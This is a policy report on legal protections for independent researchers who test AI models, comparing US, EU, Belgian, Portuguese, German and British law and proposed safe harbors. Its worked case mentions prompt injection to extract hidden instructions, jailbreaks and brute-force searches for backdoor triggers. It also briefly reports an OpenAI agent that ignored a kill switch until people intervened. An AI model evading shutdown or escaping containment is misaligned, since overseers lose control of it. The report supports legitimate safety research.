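The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields private parties, including individuals, from lawsuits over sharing information about security threats and vulnerabilities, if they follow its procedures. It could protect a researcher when she shares a finding, but not for the testing that produced it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says legal protection for AI research outside security is much less clear. As of mid-November, the Act was due to expire in December 2026.

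The task force's plans could still change. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force is considering requiring developers to report incidents. It has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations, so the deadline is about 1 February 2027. A reporting duty might give outside findings more weight if developers had to pass on incidents that researchers brought to them.

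The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September also provides for audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But the Accord is voluntary, and agreeing to accept an external auditor does not commit a company to tolerate testing by researchers it did not invite.

### The European code of practice

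The EU's AI Act has no general safe harbor for independent testers. The nearest equivalent is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, which in practice are the most capable ones.

Once such a model is on the market, a developer that has signed the chapter should give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

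- the version that is most capable with respect to the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, if it has one
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model

The developer publishes its criteria for assessing applications from evaluators and promises not to train its models on their tests without permission. Most importantly, it promises no "legal or technical retaliation" against them for their testing or for publishing their findings. That wording covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, so it combines the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024.

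To qualify, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The developer can take longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's bounty policy sets no deadline for the company's consent to publication, so the code would be a considerable improvement for an evaluator who qualified.

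The promise against retaliation probably doesn't cover an uninvited researcher. It comes after the rules on giving evaluators access, and the natural reading is that it protects the people who received access under those rules. She could apply for access, but if the developer turned her down and she ran the same test from a paid account, the ordinary terms of service would apply.

Her research topic may also exclude her. The chapter concentrates on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A search for a hidden objective fits loss of control quite well, but a study of whether a coding model writes weaker programs for one organisation fits none of the four neatly. Developers also don't have to give this kind of access to a model if they can show it is as safe as one already assessed.

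Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission can fine developers that breach those duties, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives a signatory a reason to keep its promise. But the code gives an evaluator who lost her account no claim of her own, so she would have to persuade the Commission to take up her case.

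EU whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and the self-employed as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. But it protects only people who learned of the breach through their work and could face retaliation there. A contracted evaluator could meet that test, but a researcher whose only connection with the developer is a subscription probably would not.

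### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right, which is rare in this field. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher who wants data that isn't public applies to the national regulator responsible for the platform, known as the Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. Her project must help explain systemic risks in the EU or assess what the platform does about them, and she must commit to publishing the results free of charge. If the regulator approves her application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes,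 for example because disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

A separate rule covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers don't need a university post to use it, so a nonprofit can qualify. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers some AI products, but not chatbots as a category. An assistant built into a designated service, such as Grok on X, is at least partly covered as a feature of that service. A standalone chatbot is harder to classify because the Act was drafted for platforms that spread users' content and search engines that look through websites. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. But the duties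 begin only some months after the Commission designates a service, and designating the search feature would not necessarily cover the model's other functions.

Where it applies, Article 40 gives a researcher access to a platform's data. It doesn't authorise her to probe a model through her own account, and it doesn't clearly entitle her to weights or activations. The data could help her find out how a service handled complaints about harmful answers, but she would still have to test the model to find a backdoor.

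### Belgium and Portugal

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system without right, at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. A researcher in Europe therefore faces much the same question as one in the United States, whether a model's refusal is a security measure. A later cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages member states not to prosecute security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but leaves the details to each state.

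Belgium introduced a legal exemption in 2023, which is now part of its 2024 law implementing NIS2. A researcher doesn't need the owner's permission, but she must act without fraudulent intent or any wish to cause harm, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to establish that a vulnerability exists. Within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, she must send a short notice to the organisation responsible and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. A full report must follow within 72 hours of the discovery. She may publish only with the Centre's agreement.

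A researcher who meets these conditions does not commit the main Belgian hacking offences. Courts have to apply this rule, which makes it a much stronger protection than the Justice Department's policy.

The deadlines make sense for a software bug, which a researcher usually discovers at an identifiable moment, but they suit the statistical search in step 1 badly. A small difference between the two sets of code may appear after 5,000 prompts and disappear by 15,000. If a "potential vulnerability" includes the first suspicious result, the researcher's 24 hours start before she knows whether she has anything to report. It would be more cautious to send the short notice early and describe the result as unconfirmed, though this warns the developer while the study is still running.

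Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law through a decree-law published in December 2025, which took effect in April 2026. To qualify, a researcher must aim only to find vulnerabilities she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek financial gain beyond her normal professional pay. She must report any finding immediately to the system's owner, to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved and to the national cybersecurity centre.

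Portuguese law also prohibits researchers from using certain techniques, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). A jailbreak often looks like social engineering, since the user invents a false identity or a sad story. The prohibition is presumably about deceiving people, and a model isn't a person, but a hostile lawyer could argue that the two are similar enough for it to apply.

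Another Portuguese condition fits AI research poorly. The researcher must keep the data she obtained confidential and delete it within ten days after the vulnerability is fixed. This is sensible for a stolen customer list, but if a court read "data" broadly enough to include 30,000 answers from a model, the rule could destroy the evidence that other scientists need to check her statistics. Developers may also need months to retrain a model and may never be able to say that a behaviour is completely fixed.

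Both laws protect research on security vulnerabilities. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor fits that definition, and so might a prompt injection that makes an agent leak files. A tendency to rate job applicants differently based on their names fits it poorly. Neither law overrides a developer's terms of service, so a researcher who is safe from prosecution can still lose her account.

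Belgium's exemption applies to systems in Belgium, but the leading models run mostly on servers elsewhere. A researcher in Brussels who tests a model hosted in California could meet every Belgian condition and still face a claim under the CFAA.

### Reform in Germany and Britain

In Germany, it is a crime for people to access data that isn't meant for them and is specially protected against unauthorised access. In November 2024, the Federal Ministry of Justice proposed that access should not count as unauthorised if it was necessary to find a security flaw and the person intended to report the flaw to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency. The draft set no fixed deadline for reporting, so it would suit long statistical studies better than the Belgian rules do.

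The governing coalition collapsed that month, and the 2024 draft did not become law. Its exception covered security flaws in IT systems, so it would not have protected research on bias and other harmful answers. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to give IT security researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse, but a promise in a coalition agreement gives researchers no defence.

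Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no public interest defence for researchers. It may also be stricter than the CFAA about people with valid accounts. Under the British Act, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". A developer could argue that its terms allow ordinary conversations but not attempts to extract hidden instructions. *Van Buren* would have no authority in a British court.

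Campaigners have sought a defence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act since 2020. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments to create one because he said criminals could use them as a loophole. By December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had committed the government to changing the Act to protect security professionals. The King's Speech of May 2026 included reform of the Act in a planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

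The announcement didn't include conditions or notice periods, so researchers can't yet compare the British plan with the Belgian law in detail. The CyberUp Campaign, which has led the push for reform, says the bill should be judged on whether it contains a clear, workable defence for good-faith work, including vulnerability research and threat intelligence. The same bill would give the police new powers against cybercriminals, and Parliament could pass those powers with a much narrower defence than campaigners want.

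AI has come up in the debate mainly as a tool for defenders. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that the 1990 Act was not written with automated scanning or testing by AI agents in mind. A defence written for such work would help someone who uses a model to search ordinary software for flaws, but it would help someone searching the model itself only if Parliament defined a vulnerability broadly enough to include flaws in models. Britain has made separate arrangements for authorised tests for child abuse material, but they do not cover tests for other flaws.

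Several of the measures in this table protect only employees or people whom a developer or regulator has approved.

| Measure | Who gets protection | From what | Does it reach flaws beyond security? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Good-faith security researchers | Federal charges under the CFAA | Not clearly, though its limits on charges apply to everyone | In the Justice Manual since 2022; the Department can withdraw it |
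| Washington State computer crime law | "White hat" security researchers | Some state hacking charges | Not clearly | In force |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Retaliation by their employer | Yes, for catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| White House guidance | Companies; accounts differ on which | Action by regulators | No sign that it covers outside research | Recommended to agencies in November 2026 |
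| EU code of practice | Evaluators who receive access from a signatory | Lawsuits and account suspension | Yes, for systemic risks | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers who meet its conditions | Refusal of platform data; no immunity for probing a model | Yes, for systemic risks on designated services | In force |
| Belgian law | Good-faith security researchers | The main hacking charges | Not clearly | In force |
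| Portuguese law | Good-faith security researchers | Charges under the cybercrime law | Not clearly | Published in December 2025; in force since April 2026 |
| German proposal | People who look for security flaws and intend to report them | Hacking charges | No | The 2024 draft lapsed; a new coalition promised reform in 2025 |
| British proposal | Security professionals and researchers, on terms not yet announced | Charges under the Computer Misuse Act | Unknown | Announced for a bill in May 2026 |

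## What would adequate protection for good-faith researchers contain?

An uninvited researcher can face prosecution, a civil suit, a contract claim and the loss of her account, and no existing measure protects her from all four. Several proposals would come closer, but most of them focus on immunity, and some flaws can be found only by looking inside the model.

### A model from social media

In 2018 the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, asked Facebook to exempt public-interest research from its bans on automated data collection and research accounts. Facebook considered the request for months, then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones. *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, which the Institute published in 2022, contains a draft statute that would leave the decision to the courts.

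The draft would make researchers and journalists immune from civil claims and criminal charges for collecting certain information from social media platforms. They would have to protect users' privacy, avoid overloading the service, and use the information only to inform the public. Anyone who met these conditions would qualify, even without credentials, because people without them do a great deal of useful research. The Institute also worried that a platform or government with the power to define "researcher" could undermine the protection.

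If a platform sued a researcher, she would have to prove that her project complied. Platforms could keep their technical barriers and build new ones, but a researcher who got past a barrier would keep her immunity.

A group of senators included the text almost unchanged in a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and the Knight Institute has since praised a version from Senators Coons and Cassidy. The bill text published by Congress pairs this safe harbor with a separate section on "qualified researchers", combining open immunity with vetted access.

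The Institute's draft would need changes to protect AI testing. It defines a platform as a service where users interact publicly, which doesn't describe a private chat with a model. It also denies protection to anyone who gives the collected information to a government body. That condition guards against surveillance, but it would also exclude a researcher who reported a dangerous finding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

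*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, asked Congress to extend the bill's safe harbor to generative AI. It also recommended that the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models cover "unsafe model behaviors" as well as security vulnerabilities. The memo supplies draft wording for the bounty but not for the safe harbor, which is harder to write. It reports that several unnamed companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them. If that is right, voluntary promises will leave gaps.

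### Two promises from each developer

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for AI testing. The accompanying paper by Longpre and colleagues includes wording for two commitments a developer could adopt.

The first is the legal safe harbor, in which the developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The developer treats the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, gives up claims under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. Researchers don't need approval beforehand, but if a dispute arises, they have to justify what they did, in court if necessary.

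In return, she tests only systems within the policy's scope, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She must not intentionally access confidential data belonging to others, and if she comes across any, she must stop, report it and delete her copies. Under this last rule, the developer in step 2 of the invented case could say that its hidden instructions are confidential data. A developer that adopts the wording should therefore state whether extracting them is allowed.

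The second commitment is the technical safe harbor, a promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. Judging conduct afterwards works less well here, because a developer that sees what looks like an attack may need to act within minutes. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to identify researchers:

- Universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers and give them API keys, and each organisation answers for any misuse of its keys. The paper suggests starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that already distributes computing credits from AI companies. The University of Michigan has played a similar intermediary role for research on Meta's user data.
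- Researchers register their plans in advance, including the topics that will break the usage policy and the dates of the work. If the developer's systems flag an account, staff compare its prompts with the registered plan. A researcher who is suspended anyway can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a time limit such as 30 days.

The second route could exclude independent researchers, because one criterion for an exemption is that the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, is the paper's only author listed without an institution. He would apparently fail this criterion of his own proposal unless an organisation vouched for him.

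### Reporting to everyone affected

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It calls for standard flaw reports, rules of engagement for researchers, and disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a legal safe harbor.

Longpre and Appel, two of the 34, describe the report form, which records the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, they recommend adding statistics on how often it appears. That would suit the statistical finding in step 1 of the invented case.

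The completed form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would pass it to everyone who might need to act, such as other developers, suppliers of training data and companies that build products on the model. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

The 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, but an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer. Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, notes that the paper also urges governments buying AI systems to prioritise those that outsiders have evaluated. A government could pressure developers this way without passing a law.

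### Four instruments compared

These proposals rely on different legal instruments. The table compares a company promise, a prosecution policy, a statutory defence and a right of access for vetted researchers.

| Instrument | Prosecution | Civil suit | Contract claim | Suspension | Who can withdraw it | Deeper access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | Still possible, but permission weakens a hacking charge | Stops the company's own claims | Stops it | Stops it only if the promise covers accounts | The company | No |
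| Prosecution policy | Much less likely for the offences it covers | No effect | No effect | No effect | The prosecuting authority | No |
| Statutory defence | Defeats charges for the offences it names | Defeats the claims it names | Defeats it if the statute overrides contracts | No effect unless the statute bans retaliation | The legislature | No |
| Right of access | Unlikely for approved tests | Unlikely for approved tests | Unlikely for approved tests | Unlawful during an approved project if the statute says so | The legislature; a regulator can also refuse or end approval | Yes, as far as the statute allows |

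Company promises are the quickest protection to put in place because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can publish testing permissions and promises of non-retaliation before any legislature acts. Companies may also benefit because, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, stating in advance that they authorise good-faith testing can help distinguish it from a reportable data breach.

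A prosecution policy offers researchers the least protection, but it is easy to improve. The Justice Department could extend its definition of good-faith research from security flaws to other AI flaws without going to Congress.

A statutory defence is the only one of the four that could stop suits by companies that have promised nothing. In the United States, Congress would have to say explicitly that the defence also overrides state hacking laws. Otherwise, a researcher who won under federal law could still lose under state law. Stanford HAI recommends that policymakers make safe harbors mandatory if companies don't adopt them voluntarily.

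The recent American bills tend to rely on vetted evaluators instead. Anthropic has circulated a draft under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that a developer could pay its evaluators if the payment did not affect their independence. The discussion draft of the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on independent verification, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes as a system of licensed organisations that would audit models. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, fund them and assign them to audits.

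Registered evaluators could see far more than a paying customer can. But registration would not help the researcher in the invented case, who has no client and started with a suspicion about one product. If Congress passed only a bill of this kind, testing might improve without any change in the legal position of uninvited testers.

### Which tests and which testers

Stanford HAI would cover research into any flaw in a general-purpose AI system, including any answer that the developer's policies forbid, unless it is otherwise illegal. That would settle the argument over whether bias or weak code counts as "security". The wording should also protect searches that find no flaws, because a researcher who runs 30,000 prompts and finds nothing has taken the same legal risk as one who finds a flaw.

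Rules for AI testing should also allow repeated trials if the researcher's plan justifies the number. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's rule that researchers take only the actions "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability. One successful break-in can meet that standard for a software bug, but proving a statistical flaw takes hundreds of answers.

Protection based on conduct is fairer to people without an institution, and it is practical when a court has months to examine the evidence. But developers have to make decisions about accounts quickly, so some use of credentials seems unavoidable. They could still accept several kinds of credentials. For example, a nonprofit might sponsor an unaffiliated tester because of flaws she had reported before.

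### Who has to prove good faith

The proposals would all prevent a company from being the sole judge of good faith, but they differ on who carries the burden of proof. The Knight Institute puts it on the researcher. Longpre and Appel would have a company refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules of engagement.

The choice affects whether she tests at all. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a test was worth $3,000 to a researcher who faced an expected legal cost of $4,000, and $3,000 of that came from a 1% chance of a $300,000 lawsuit. A defence that she could establish only at a full trial would save her nothing unless it also discouraged companies from suing. If a judge could end the case early, so that it cost her $50,000, her expected cost would fall to

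0.05 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $1,500,

and she would go ahead. A workable compromise would be for her to produce a dated plan, her logs and any report she sent, after which the company would need specific evidence of a breach to continue.

Protection should also begin when testing begins. HackerOne's guidance warns that if a researcher gets protection by accepting terms when she submits her report, the status of everything she did beforehand is uncertain.

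### Deadlines and dangerous findings

Ninety days is a reasonable default deadline. Developers can often patch software in that time, but a fault in a model's weights may require retraining, which can take longer. If the deadline can't be extended, some researchers will publish flaws before they are fixed, but a developer who can extend it alone can postpone publication forever. The Disclosure Coordination Center would have someone other than the developer judge requests for more time.

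For a statistical flaw, the reporting period could start when the result passes a threshold that the researcher set in her plan, so that she doesn't have to report every fluctuation.

Researchers should hold back some details even after the deadline, such as the prompts for a universal jailbreak. Deciding whom to tell privately is harder. Longpre and Appel note that many flaws affect several companies' models, which makes it riskier to report them before there is a fix. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the prompts (an invented figure), sending them to 20 organisations would create a 33% chance of at least one leak. The Center could send the working prompts only to organisations able to fix the flaw, and a description to the other recipients.

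### Third parties, accounts and agents

A developer can't waive a third party's legal claims, but it can avoid prompting them. GitHub, which hosts software projects, tells researchers that it will pass details of a report to an affected third party only after that party has promised not to sue. It shares a researcher's name only with her written permission. AI developers could copy both rules, but the rules wouldn't help if the third party discovered the test on its own, which only a statute could address.

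A statute shouldn't bar every such claim, though. There is a good case for protecting a researcher who stores a few memorised sentences to measure copying, but if her agent damages a company's servers, the company should still be able to recover its losses.

Restoring a researcher's account may not repair an interrupted study. If an appeal takes 30 days, the developer may have updated the model by then, and prompts sent before and after the suspension would test different systems. An adequate remedy would include access to the original version for long enough to finish the study, and a refund of anything the researcher paid while locked out. When the evidence of misuse is weak, the developer could limit how fast the account can send prompts during the review instead of closing it.

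The 2024 wording requires researchers to respect systems outside the scope and avoid disrupting services, which is too vague for agents that can leave a test. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a "kill switch" and kept running until people intervened. To qualify for protection, researchers who test agents should therefore have to use a network barrier and a way to stop the agent that works even if it doesn't respond. A researcher whose agent escaped despite these precautions, and who reported it promptly, could keep her protection from prosecution but remain liable for the damage.

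### Would attackers use it as cover?

The main objection to an AI safe harbor is that attackers could hide behind it, which is also why Facebook refused the Knight Institute's request. Requiring researchers to justify their work afterwards should keep attackers from abusing a legal safe harbor, since someone who sold malware could not produce a credible research plan and a disclosure report.

A later check works less well for accounts, because the harm may happen before the check. In a hypothetical example, a developer's systems flag 10,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to researchers. If 1% of the other 9,900 users had registered a convincing false plan, 99 of them would be exempt, almost as many as the researchers. Checks with a sponsoring institution might cut the rate to 0.1%, or about ten accounts. A developer would therefore want more than a form that anyone can fill in.

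Klyman and colleagues go further and say that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Some adversaries will, but publishing a jailbreak also gives it to people who could never have found it themselves. The 2024 paper is more cautious and says the trade-off needs more empirical study.

### Would it expose secrets?

Developers worry that protected researchers would reveal trade secrets or users' data. The proposals therefore protect only researchers who keep such material confidential. This condition reduces the risk, but a careless researcher could still post a secret, and the developer couldn't undo the disclosure. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a tension between letting in more researchers and making sure they all comply.

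A legal safe harbor for testing through ordinary accounts exposes little that a determined customer couldn't already obtain, but a right to inspect weights or training data exposes much more, and confidentiality rules alone would not be enough. Secure environments could reduce the risk of exposure, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that existing secure auditing infrastructure falls short of what is possible.

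### Would poor reports swamp the developers?

If more people can test safely, more will send in mistaken or trivial reports. Longpre and Appel would address this with the standard form, which makes reports easier to reproduce and sort by urgency. The form screens out reports with missing details, but it does much less to stop false reports that look complete, which a language model can now write in seconds.

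A large developer could probably afford to review the reports it receives. If it received 500 a week and spent 20 minutes on each, it would need about four full-time staff. A shared Center would have a harder job because it would receive reports about every developer's models and might pass a convincing but false one to dozens of companies. It could ask a second person to reproduce a flaw before reporting it widely, but that would delay urgent warnings.

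### Would vetting shut out outsiders?

Longpre and colleagues propose independent vetting partly because company programmes seem to favour people with contacts. They acknowledge that a company could still choose only a few partners or leave out its critics. To prevent this, they want the National AI Research Resource to help select a network that includes nonprofits and international universities.

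A partner university would still have more to lose from approving the wrong person than to gain from approving an unknown with a good idea, because it must answer for every misuse of its keys. It would therefore tend to pick established researchers with safe projects. People whom no institution will sponsor need a second route, in which a reviewer looks at what they did rather than who they are. This route would be slower, and the people using it would probably be wrongly suspended more often than academics.

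### What immunity can't provide

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that outside evaluators need both access to models and permission to test them. In the invented case, suppose the weak code comes from a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary sequence of three tokens. Even if every prosecutor and company had promised to leave the researcher alone, the researcher might still lack the access needed to find the trigger.

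With the 50,000-token vocabulary from the earlier example, she has to send about 125 trillion tokens to try every three-token sequence, even if she packs her prompts so tightly that nearly every token completes a new sequence. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that costs $125 million before she pays for any answers. Trying every four-token sequence would cost 50,000 times as much, or $6.25 trillion.

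With the weights, she could run a backdoor scanner like Microsoft's. It might miss the trigger, but she would have a realistic chance of finding it, which legal immunity alone could not give her.

When a developer has already chosen an evaluator, one contract can cover both access and legal protection: *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests adding a safe harbor to the evaluator's access agreement, along with a procedure for responding if a court or authority demands her files. An uninvited researcher has no such agreement, but a right of access could still help her if vetted teams had to consider referrals from outsiders. She could bring them the statistical pattern from step 1, and they could look for its cause in the weights and training data.

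The last table shows how the four instruments would apply to her five steps if the company promise and the statute covered all kinds of flaws, which most existing promises and statutes don't.

| Step | Company promise | Prosecution policy | Statutory defence | Right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send 30,000 automated prompts | Removes the contract risk; protects her account only if it says so | Adds little, since a charge is already unlikely | Removes the legal risk, but the developer can still close her account | Could guarantee her account and the volume, if a regulator approves the project |
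| 2. Extract the hidden instructions | Permits it if the instructions are within scope | Makes a federal hacking charge less likely; a trade secret suit remains possible | Protects her if it covers trade secret and contract claims as well as hacking | Could make the developer hand over the text, so that she needs no prompt injection |
| 3. Fine-tune a copy | Can permit training examples that the usage policy forbids | Adds almost nothing | Removes contract claims, but the developer needn't offer fine-tuning | Could require fine-tuning, or access to the weights themselves |
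| 4. Run the model as an agent | Covers only the developer's own systems | May not cover an accidental entry into someone else's computer | Could prevent prosecution if she met containment rules; victims could still claim damages | Could provide an isolated place to run the test |
| 5. Publish | Protects her if she follows the disclosure rules, which may include a company veto | Doesn't stop a civil suit | Could protect publication after a fixed delay | Could guarantee publication of her conclusions, with secrets removed |
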